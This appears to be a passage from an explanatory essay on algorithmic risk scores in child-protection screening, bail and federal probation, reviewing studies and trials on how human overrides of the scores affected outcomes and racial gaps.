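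In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses these data into a score from 1 to 20. The first version used one model to estimate the chance that the county would place a child outside the home, and another to estimate the chance that someone would report the child again. The software turned each estimate into a rank, with each number covering about 5 percent of cases, so a 20 meant that the child was among the riskiest 5 percent. The worker saw the highest number that either model gave to any child in the report.

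The tool marked a report as a "mandatory screen-in" only if the placement score, which predicted removal from home, reached 18 for any child. Screening out such a report required a supervisor's approval. A score of 19 from the model that predicted repeat reports did not alone require this approval. Later versions predict only removal because, according to the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), high scores for repeat reports could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

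The Associated Press reported that families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores. Parents can't point out a wrong score, so staff have to notice it.

### When the tool showed the wrong score

Between August 2016 and December 2017, the tool sometimes miscalculated its scores because some database queries returned zeros instead of a family's history. A parent with a long record could therefore look like one with none. The fault created a comparison that researchers could not ethically have arranged, since they would have had to show workers wrong scores for real children on purpose. Fogliato and colleagues used it as a natural experiment.

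Researchers recalculated the scores from the stored data and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close. The recalculated scores are what the model should have displayed, not a child's real risk. They can also include information nobody had during the call, for example if the county later recorded a different person as the perpetrator.

Workers paid attention to the tool. In an extended analysis of 23,626 reports from before and after its introduction, Fogliato and colleagues found that workers screened in 77 percent of reports with a recalculated placement score of 18 or more, up from 65 percent before the tool. For the other reports, the share fell from 61 to 49 percent. Decisions had barely changed between 2015 and early 2016, so a longer trend is an unlikely explanation.

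Workers sometimes overrode the tool, and did so more often when it was wrong. In their first analysis, published in 2020, Fogliato and colleagues found that workers screened in 66 percent of all reports marked as mandatory and 57 percent of those the tool had marked by mistake. Workers still went along with most of the wrong marks, though some of those families may have needed a visit anyway because of what the caller said.

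Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. After investigators visited, the county offered services in more than half of the cases that should have scored higher and 15 percent of the others. The investigators had not seen the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

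The main weakness of this evidence is that the fault's effect depended on what was in a family's records, so families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in ways that workers could see. The extended analysis partly allows for this by comparing reports with similar recalculated scores and allegations, handled by the same worker in the same month of the year. The odds of screening in a report whose score was too low were still about 1.7 times the odds for a comparable report with a correct score (95 percent interval 1.5 to 1.9).

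Workers seem to have deferred more when the tool wrongly required a supervisor's approval. The odds of screening in such a report were about 2.4 times what they would have been without the error. If workers would otherwise have investigated half of these families, the error would have raised that to about 71 percent. Fogliato and colleagues call this a slight tendency towards automation bias, but the estimated effect is large. The evidence for it is weak, because there were only 41 such reports and the result (p = 0.02) missed the researchers' strict standard of 0.01. Investigations that followed these errors also seemed less likely to lead to services. Even if the effect is real, the study does not show whether workers wanted to avoid asking a supervisor or took the requirement as a sign of danger.

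Fogliato and colleagues suggest that workers caught errors partly because they could still see the correct history in the county's data system, and because many had learned the job before the tool existed. Staff who have always had a score may be worse at working without one. Dana's reviewer would have a harder task because the address record itself is wrong. The original data would show the second household again, so the reviewer would have to believe the lease over the record.

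Green cites the Allegheny County case as a partial counterexample, but it doesn't show that the tool improved the county's decisions overall. The share of investigated reports that led to new services rose from 14 to 17 percent after the county introduced the tool. The 2019 evaluation published by the county's Department of Human Services found mixed results, including a possible slight fall in accuracy on one measure.

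### Racial gaps with and without the tool

Before Allegheny County introduced the tool, its workers screened in 68 percent of reports involving Black children and 59 percent of other reports. Afterwards they screened in 62 and 53 percent, so the gap stayed at nine percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest scores, the rates would have been 66 and 51 percent, a gap of 15 points.

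In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined four years of decisions. They found that the gap between Black and white children would have been 20 points under the algorithm alone, but was nine points when workers decided with its help. Workers told the researchers that they considered the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limits.

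Part of this comparison is hypothetical, because the county never let the tool decide alone. A smaller gap isn't necessarily better either, since the children whom workers chose not to investigate may not have been safe. Nor can the comparison show how the tool affected workers, which requires comparing their decisions with and without it. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied the tool's introduction and found that it reduced the gaps between Black and white children in both screening and removal from home. Vaithianathan helped build the tool, so confirmation by independent researchers would be welcome.

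A tool can reduce the racial gap in workers' decisions even if the gap would be larger if its scores alone determined decisions. It might do so by showing workers that a Black family they would have investigated has a low score. It is harder to reconcile Rittenhouse and colleagues, who found that the tool narrowed the gap, with Fogliato and colleagues, who found no change after its introduction.

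### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. Software showed them a risk score for some households, chosen at random, and no score for the rest, so the two groups of families should be alike in other respects. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

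The AEA RCT Registry (2020), where economists publish plans for their experiments, describes a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove a child from home within two years. The score relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. The teams heard the allegation read aloud before they looked at the score, and they could ignore the score or choose not to look at it. They wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

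A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Grimon and Mills contrast this with an earlier trial of a similar tool by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, which assigned days and teams instead of families. A family in that trial could have a score in March and none in May, which makes any later difference between the groups harder to detect. The trial was also disrupted by COVID-19 and lacked the statistical power to detect effects on children.

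Grimon and Mills measured those effects using hospital records from across the state, a good choice because neither the social workers nor the model produced them. They counted six kinds of visit associated with abuse or neglect, starting 30 days after the first report so that check-ups prompted by the investigation would not distort the results. The intervals below are calculated from their published standard errors, and a single visit can count in more than one row.

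| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −6.9 | −15.3 to +1.5 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 | −7.1 to +0.3 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 | −4.9 to +1.7 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 | −6.9 to +0.1 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.2 to +0.2 |
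| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 to +0.5 |

All six measures fell, but each interval includes zero, so none is conclusive on its own. Injury visits fell by 21 percent, and the data are compatible with a range from a 43 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. When Grimon and Mills combined the six measures into one index of harm, it fell by 0.050 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.099 to −0.001. A standard deviation measures how much children typically differ from the average. For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations worse than those who did not.

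The combined result is barely statistically significant. It is also less convincing because Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes in advance but not the index that combined them. The clearest result, from another analysis they had not planned, was that the share of children in the worst 1 percent for harm fell from 1.5 to 0.6 percent.

The findings on inequality are weaker still. When teams had the score, the gaps in harm shrank by an estimated 50 to 80 percent for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls, but these changes could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly statistically significant result, which came from a software error that Grimon and Mills have since corrected. Among children with below-median risk scores, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, and the gap almost disappeared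 when teams could see the score. But the whole trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

### Why children did better when staff didn't follow the score

The teams investigated about 30 percent of reports whether or not they had a score. They did not shift their investigations towards high-scoring children, so the benefit cannot have come from following the scores.

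For example, suppose two children both score 18 and the team can investigate only one. An investigator visited the first family last month, and the caller has repeated an old complaint. Nobody has reported the second family for two years, but the caller now describes a violent new partner in the home. A team that spends most of its time piecing together the histories may choose the first child because the file is thicker. A team that gets the history as a single number has more time to notice what has changed, and may choose the second. The number of investigations and the average score of the children investigated are the same either way, but the team given the number is more likely to prevent an injury.

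The score predicts how likely the agency is to remove a child, but the team needs to know whether a visit would help. In the trial, 30 percent of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another investigation might have added little.

Grimon and Mills tested whether teams chose better when they had the score. Better choices would mean that the children screened out were safer and those screened in were in more danger. Later harm among screened-out children was 0.060 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, although the interval (−0.125 to +0.005) includes zero. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of screened-in children when teams had the score, compared with 6 percent when they did not, a difference of 5 points (interval 1 to 9). The investigators did not normally know the score, which makes it less likely that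 they found more injuries simply because they looked harder.

When teams had the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings or custody and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Each increase was about four percentage points, though the one for siblings or custody could be due to chance. Nearly all of the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The score may have helped by freeing attention, but seeing any number might also have reminded teams to think about family history.

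Notes include only what someone thought worth writing down. Eiermann and colleagues (2026) instead studied transcripts of staff talking about scores, and found that staff ignored middling scores and explained away those that conflicted with their own view. Ignoring a middling score such as 10 is often reasonable, since it shows little more than that the family is near the middle. But such a score could also be a useful warning to a worker who is convinced that a family is dangerous.

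Explaining away a score is harder to judge. Suppose a worker dismisses a score of 19 because most of the family's record concerns an older brother who has moved out. She may have spotted something the model missed, or she may be defending her first impression. Her explanation would sound the same either way, so an agency would have to find out what happened to children whose scores staff dismissed.

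In Colorado, children whom teams screened out despite seeing a high score seem to have been fairly safe. Among screened-out children who scored 20, average harm was about 0.1 standard deviations above the norm when teams could see the score, and almost 0.6 above when they could not. Few children were in these groups, and the difference is uncertain (p = 0.07). If it is real, a rule like Allegheny's, which pushes staff to investigate the highest scores, would have added little once teams had the tool.

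Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They could not test this directly, partly because the law requires the county to investigate some low-scoring children, so they made assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Teams with the score still did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference could be due to chance. Their conclusion that people and algorithm together would outperform automation is plausible, but their evidence on child harm does not establish it.

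### A second trial, in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny. In the trial, some received a risk score alongside the usual case records.

Here, decisions did follow the score more closely. The county placed more of the children with the highest predicted risk in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps, although this does not show that it left them unchanged.

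| | Colorado | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the score | Teams choosing which reports to investigate | Supervisors choosing which cases to examine more closely |
| How decisions changed | Same number of investigations, for different children | More placements and services at the highest predicted risk |
| Main evidence on children | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |

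Later reports are a less reliable measure of safety than hospital visits. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents someone might have reported, so reports could fall even if the child would have been safe at home. Reports also depend on who sees the child. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found no clear change in later reports overall. Reports from police fell by 12.5 percent and those from schools and other educators rose by 7.6 percent, but both changes could be due to chance.

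Foster care separates a child from their family, so an extra placement is justified only if the child would otherwise have come to enough harm. Nobody can observe what would have happened at home. The Northampton trial is therefore better evidence that a score can change what supervisors do than that all the extra placements were right.

### What carries over to benefits, policing and immigration

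Neither trial tested a score that stops a payment, so an agency cannot cite them in support of the rule that withholds Dana's rent. Staff in Colorado were deciding whether to look more closely at a family, and the nearest equivalent in a benefit agency is choosing which claims to check. An investigation can be frightening and intrusive, but it gives the family a chance to show that the report was wrong. Withholding Dana's rent harms her before anyone has established the facts.

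Working conditions matter too. The Colorado teams discussed each family together and had a new allegation that the model had not used. A benefit reviewer who works alone and has fifteen seconds for each claim is in a very different position, even if the score is just as accurate.

A benefit agency could run a better trial than either county, because it can find out whether a claim was correct. It could hide the score from reviewers for a random half of claims, then have other staff fully check a random sample from each half without knowing which half a claim came from. The agency should count both the honest claims that reviewers delayed and the incorrect ones they paid. Counting only the fraud they caught would make a score look successful even if it just made reviewers suspicious of everyone.

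In policing, it is hard to find an outcome that does not depend on what the police do. If a score sends officers to an address more often, they will probably record more offences there, and the score will seem right. Hospital visits for assault or surveys of victims could provide an independent check, as hospital records did in Colorado, although they would miss many kinds of crime.

Immigration decisions are harder still to evaluate this way. If an official deports someone who should have been allowed to stay, the harm may happen abroad, where no agency records it. The government could instead ask experienced caseworkers to decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the recommendation. This would show whether officials applied the rules correctly, but not what later happened to the people. It would be a useful check on the Home Office's IPIC tool, where rejecting a recommendation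 takes more work than accepting one. The closest child-protection evidence on the effect of such extra work comes from 41 reports in Allegheny County that wrongly required a supervisor's approval. Workers appear to have deferred to the tool in those cases.

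## Judging overrides when some outcomes are never seen: bail decisions

Dana's agency can still find out whether her claim was honest if it refuses to pay her, but a court that keeps a defendant in jail can't find out how he would have behaved outside. American judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant can go home until the trial, and many of them see a score for the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested again. The judge's decision determines which cases get an outcome, a problem known as selective labels. The missing outcomes distort any model that an agency retrains on such cases and make it hard to tell whether an override was right.

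Suppose a judge and a score each sort the same 100 defendants.

| | Score recommends release | Score recommends detention |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 70 people, 7 commit misconduct | 10 people, 5 commit misconduct |
| Judge detains | 10 people, outcome unknown | 10 people, outcome unknown |

The judge released 80 people, and 12 of them (15 percent) committed misconduct. The score would also have released 80 people, but outcomes are recorded for only 70 of them. An analyst who uses only those 70 finds 7 cases of misconduct, or 10 percent, and concludes that the score is safer.

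That comparison leaves out the ten people the judge detained against the recommendation. She may have read that they had threatened a witness. The court's records don't show how many of them would have committed misconduct if released. If eight would have, the true misconduct rate among the 80 people the score recommended for release is 15 in 80, or 19 percent, and her overrides prevented harm. If none would have, the rate is 9 percent, and she detained all ten unnecessarily.

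### Comparing judges at the same release rate

A judge's strictness also affects her results. One who releases only the safest-looking half of defendants will probably see little misconduct, even if she is no better than her colleagues at predicting it. A fair test therefore compares her with an algorithm that releases the same share of people:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate

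The result is zero if the judge ranks defendants as the algorithm does and is only stricter or more lenient. It is positive if her ranking is worse than the algorithm's and negative if it is better.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used an early version of this comparison in 2018. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they estimated that a machine-learning algorithm could have cut crime, mostly measured as missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, not just the next most dangerous. The study compared judges with an algorithm that would replace them, so it could not show what happens when judges see a score and override it.

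Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied such overrides in a large mid-Atlantic US city, using records of 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges saw one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. A 6 for new arrests triggered a recommendation to detain, which happened in about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of those to release.

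The method depends on cases being assigned to judges nearly at random. The court runs day and night and its judges rotate, so people arrested at about the same time and place get a lenient or a strict judge largely by chance. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the behaviour of those people shows how similar people jailed by strict judges would have behaved if released.

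Suppose one judge releases 80 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm would release, and 12 percent of those released commit misconduct. Another judge releases 90 percent, and 13 percent of those released commit misconduct. Since both judges received similar defendants, extending a straight line through these two results to a release rate of 100 percent gives a misconduct rate of 14 percent. This is an estimate of the group's misconduct rate if the algorithm's recommendations had been final.

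Angelova and colleagues drew this line through the results of all 62 judges. For the 84.5 percent of defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the line gave a misconduct rate of 13.8 percent. They repeated the calculation for stricter and looser cut-offs, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate found among the judges. A judge who released 84.5 percent of defendants and had a misconduct rate of 17 percent would be 3.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

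Finally, they estimated what share of judges really did better or worse than the algorithm, after allowing for luck. A judge with 100 cases can look good or bad by chance, and most of the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to use alone.

The method needs three assumptions, and the researchers could test each of them only in part.

| Assumption | What they checked | What remains uncertain |
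|---|---|---|
| Cases reach judges nearly at random | Judges on comparable shifts received defendants with similar recorded characteristics | Differences that nobody recorded |
| The line can be extended to full release | Other ways of extending it gave similar results; in a more cautious version, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm | How the detained defendants would have behaved |
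| Judges are trying only to prevent misconduct | Results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and groups of defendants | Aims that leave no trace in the records |

Comparing judges with one another gives a much more precise estimate than simpler methods do. Without that comparison, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether all or none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct.

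### What the overrides did

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15 percent of the mean (95 percent interval 1.4 to 3.4 points, calculated from the published standard error). The researchers estimate that following the algorithm without changing the judges' release rates would have prevented about 300 offences a year.

About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the abstract of the *Review of Economic Studies* version. Given the working paper's standard error, the share who did better could be anywhere from almost none to 22 percent.

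Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than chance. Releasing defendants by lottery would produce the average misconduct rate for all defendants, which the researchers estimated at 14.7 percent. The rate among the defendants judges actually released was 15.9 percent. Strict judges did not have lower misconduct rates than lenient ones, as they would have if they had been good at picking out dangerous defendants. The 70 percent figure is much less certain than the others, with an interval from about 42 to 97 percent.

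Angelova and colleagues point out that the city could have lowered its misconduct rate, the share of released defendants who commit misconduct, by releasing everyone. But total misconduct would have risen. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and about 13 in every 100 defendants were released and committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, it would have been about 15 in every 100. Whether keeping 17 more people in every 100 out of jail justifies that increase is a value judgement.

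### What the better judges did differently

The differences between judges lasted. Among 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half of the period, a judge whose first-half record predicted a result one point worse than the algorithm's was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain all of the variation.

To find out what better judges did, the researchers divided the judges into two groups. They called a judge "high-skill" if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent. This is a loose definition, since a judge with an 85 percent chance of doing worse would qualify. The comparison is therefore between judges who probably or possibly did at least as well as the algorithm and judges who almost certainly did worse.

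Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. An agency that looked only at override rates could not have told the groups apart. Experience, gender, race, political party and having a law degree did not clearly predict which group a judge was in. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, although the interval runs from 1 to 48 points.

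The groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. The judges' report on each defendant included the details of the charge, the home address and any concerns that a pretrial officer had noted. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or about whom the officer had noted a concern, though both facts predicted misconduct.

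Weaker judges also released fewer people after hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and such crimes were rare, so the case gave judges very little information about the next defendant. Yet the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and 0.7 points for white ones.

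In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, those in the better group gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford when setting bail, and less to race. They were also more likely to order drug treatment or supervision, while the weaker judges more often required money. This fits the idea that good judges know which extra facts matter, but the survey was small and the researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive.

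The same rule on overrides would therefore have opposite effects on different judges. Banning overrides would have reduced misconduct overall in this city, but it would also have stopped some judges from correcting the algorithm's mistakes. Allowing all overrides preserves those corrections but also permits the judges' own mistakes, which are much more common. An agency that writes one rule for all its staff, as probation agencies often do, has to accept one of these drawbacks.

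The estimates were too imprecise to identify most of the better judges, so it would be hard to give discretion only to them. Starting with judges' reasons for overriding the score would be safer. The court could tell judges that an out-of-state address is a poor ground for detention, for example, or add the pretrial officer's concerns to the score. Angelova and colleagues also suggest regular feedback on released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. Feedback limited to those defendants could make judges harsher, because they would not hear about the releases that went well.

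### When only the recommendation changes

An agency usually introduces a score and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which one changes decisions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate their effects because Kentucky already had a score when it added a recommendation.

Kentucky's score gave defendants up to 24 points for their answers to twelve yes-or-no questions, which McKay (2025) reproduces in *Who decides?*. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and lacking a verified local address for the past year added two. A pretrial officer telephoned the judge and could say whether the risk was low, moderate or high, but did not give the number of points.

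In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges require no money to release defendants with low or moderate risk, meaning a score below 14. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the score was calculated. A judge could override the recommendation with a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk".

The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31 percent, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. If judges had cared only about the information in the score, nothing should have changed.

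The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, and this may have caused some of that increase. To estimate how often judges had already used the risk level, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. She put the figure at about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she concluded that the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by 30 to 40 percent for defendants just below the high-risk line. Few of these defendants had been released this way before, so the increase amounts to about five or six more people in every 100. Her estimate for this group before the adjustment was about 40 percent. McKay's article gives 50 percent for the same group, but in Albright's paper that figure describes low- and moderate-risk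 defendants as a whole.

Another check supports the same conclusion. When people accused of minor offences had no risk factors at all, the judge learned nothing new from the label "low risk". Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group.

Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can prove that a person she jailed would have behaved well. The missing outcomes that trouble researchers therefore also give judges a reason to be harsh. Once the law recommended release, a judge could say she had followed it, and as Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

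In her model, a judge compares the blame she expects from each choice. Suppose a defendant has a 20 percent chance of committing misconduct if released, and the judge rates the blame for that at 10. The expected blame for release is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If money bail has a 60 percent chance of keeping him in jail, and the judge rates the blame for that at 3, the expected blame is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so she requires money bail. If a recommendation to release reduces the blame for misconduct from 10 to 8, the expected blame for release falls to 1.6 and she releases him, even though her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

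The results fit this model, but they do not measure blame directly. Judges may also have thought that the legislature had told them what the public wanted and that they ought to comply. Albright claims more broadly, in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, that recommendations can change the consequences of certain decisions for the decision-maker, and can influence decisions by affecting preferences as well as predictions.

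Either way, the study gives some support for protecting reviewers who make a reasoned override. Dana's reviewer might be more willing to pay her if the agency's rule for a score of 35 percent were "pay unless the file shows a second household", because he would no longer be responsible for ignoring a warning.

Another weakness of the override rate is that it can depend on where the cut-off is set. The Kentucky legislature chose 14, although a cut-off of 4 would have matched how often judges were already releasing people without money bail. With the lower cut-off, judges would probably have had much less reason to override. An auditor might then have praised the tool or worried that judges were deferring to it, even though only the legislature's cut-off had changed.

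### A trial with and without the score

Neither study shows whether judges make better decisions when they see a score than when they don't. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) tested this in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. They randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, along with a recommendation. The judge either required cash bail or released the person on a signature alone. The trial covered 1,891 cases, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

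Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody knows how people who received cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. Random selection gets around this. Suppose each group has 100 people, and the same unknown number *N* in each would commit misconduct if released on a signature.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Received cash bail | 25 | 28 |
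| Released on a signature and committed misconduct | 20 | 18 |
| Received cash bail unnecessarily | 45 − *N* | 46 − *N* |
| Total mistakes | 65 − *N* | 64 − *N* |

Without the score, 20 of the *N* people went free, so the other *N* − 20 received cash bail. The remaining 25 − (*N* − 20) = 45 − *N* people given cash bail received it unnecessarily. With the score, the same reasoning gives 46 − *N*. Nobody can work out the total number of mistakes in either group, but the judge makes one fewer with the score whatever *N* is. The comparison works because chance makes *N* about the same in both groups.

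In the real trial, seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the overall rate of mistakes was unchanged. One likely reason is that the score changed few decisions. Without seeing the recommendation, the judge disagreed with it in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points. The analysis uses interim data from one county, so a small benefit or harm remains possible.

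The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate limits on how well it would have done. When the judge and the score disagreed, the score was usually harsher. In those cases the judge had released the person, so the researchers could see what happened. They found that the score alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. A large language model deciding alone would also have done worse.

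This seems to contradict the study of the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm beat most judges, but the two studies differed in place, tool, decision and test. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as the county used it, cut-off included. An algorithm that ranks people well but has too strict a cut-off could do better than judges on the first test and worse on the second. An agency deciding whether its staff should follow a recommendation needs the second test, and if it can still change the cut-off, it needs the first as well.

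Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place this research in a sequence of three questions: whether a score predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better with it. They conclude that scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They do not discuss Albright's study, in which a recommendation backed by law had a larger effect on bail.

They also see no evidence that judges rely too much on scores, and cite research on sentencing in Virginia in which the influence of the recommendations declined over time. This eases the worry that judges obey scores blindly, but it does not show whether they follow the right recommendations. Very few bail cases have a known right answer that could be used to test that.

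### When judges have other aims

All these comparisons count an override as a mistake if it leads to more misconduct. But a judge might release a mother because her children have nobody else to look after them, even though he knows she is riskier than someone he jailed. He would look bad at predicting even though his prediction was right. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem, because the comparison leaves out something the decision-maker values.

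Angelova and colleagues reply that bail judges in the city they studied may not legally pursue such aims. The law allows them to consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. A judge who released the mother for her children's sake would therefore still have done worse at his legal task, though not because he failed to predict misconduct.

The researchers also tested whether judges were pursuing other aims. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, to allow for judges who care more about violent crime than about missed hearings, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Results were similar for missed hearings alone, which matters because new arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. Concern for racial equality does not explain the poor results either, because more accurate judges tended to have smaller racial gaps among defendants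 with the same risk. In every group the researchers examined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

These tests make it unlikely that other aims explain the whole result, but they can't detect a preference based on something missing from the data, such as who is looking after the children. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the data of Kleinberg and colleagues with weaker assumptions about what judges wanted. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Whether an algorithm should take over every decision depended on how much weight one gave to avoiding jail versus avoiding misconduct.

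The legal reply works only where the law sets a single aim that someone can measure. It fails for sentencing, where a judge may also consider punishment and deterrence, and it could fail for Dana too. If the law lets her reviewer pay a doubtful claim to prevent an eviction, an audit that counts only incorrect claims would record a lawful decision as an error. The agency would need to have reviewers record when they override a score because of hardship, and judge those overrides separately from ones where the reviewer disputes the facts.

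## Setting rules for when officials may override: probation and prisons

Federal probation officers in the United States already have to record why they depart from a score. They supervise people who have left prison or are serving a sentence in the community, and they assess each one with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). The officer fills in 15 items about the person's criminal history, education and work, drug and alcohol use, social circle and attitudes. The answers produce a score from 0 to 18, which puts the person at one of four risk levels. The level guides how closely the officer supervises them.

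| PCRA score | Level | Contacts per month | New arrest within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Low | 1.1 | 4.0% |
| 6 to 9 | Low/moderate | 1.7 | 10.9% |
| 10 to 12 | Moderate | 2.5 | 21.0% |
| 13 or more | High | 3.3 | 32.0% |

The last two columns describe people whose level nobody changed. Both columns come from *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), which covers 58,524 people. The contacts include conversations with relatives, employers and treatment providers.

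Officers may raise or lower someone's risk level if they think the score is wrong. Policy overrides cover people convicted of a sex offence, persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. Any other override is discretionary, and the officer must justify it in writing. A supervisor must approve both kinds, and court policy says that overrides should be rare.

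### Almost every override went up

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the assessed risk level in 10.6 percent of cases, and about 99 percent of those overrides raised it. The researchers compared how well the original and changed levels ranked the same people by risk of a new arrest within two years, not counting breaches of supervision rules.

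| Type of override | People | AUC of original levels | AUC of changed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Policy, sex offence | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

These figures cover only the people whose level an officer changed. The other 89 percent kept theirs, so the ranking of everyone on supervision worsened less.

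The biggest loss came from the policy on sex offences. Officers moved 93 percent of this group to the high level, whatever they had scored. The original levels had separated these people quite well, since 6.5 percent of those who scored low had a new arrest, compared with 25 percent of those who scored moderate. The override put nearly all of both groups at the same level. When someone who had a new arrest is at the same level as someone who did not, the AUC counts the pair as half right, so it would have been exactly 0.5 if officers had moved the whole group to high. By the published rates, about 89 percent of pairs were tied in this way.

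The AUC can't show whether the policy was wrong, because it counts a new arrest for shoplifting the same as one for rape. An agency may reasonably watch someone closely because a new offence would be terrible, even if unlikely. Officials also doubted that a general tool worked for people convicted of sex offences. Cohen and colleagues respond by citing later research that found the PCRA does predict new arrests in this group, including arrests for violence. Many people in the group also have fewer new arrests than other people on supervision.

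Under the policy, officers were to start these people at the high level while assessing them, then move down anyone who was not a serious danger. The courts have since changed the policy so that officers investigate before they set a level.

### Reasons the score had already counted

Discretionary overrides did less damage to the ranking, partly because most of them moved people only one level. But many of the reasons officers gave were weak. Officers cited drug or alcohol problems in a quarter of these overrides, failure to comply with supervision in 12 percent and criminal history in 10 percent. More than half of the reasons, including these three, were things the PCRA already measures. Other officers cited electronic monitoring or the collection of fines, which make more work for the officer but don't make the person more dangerous.

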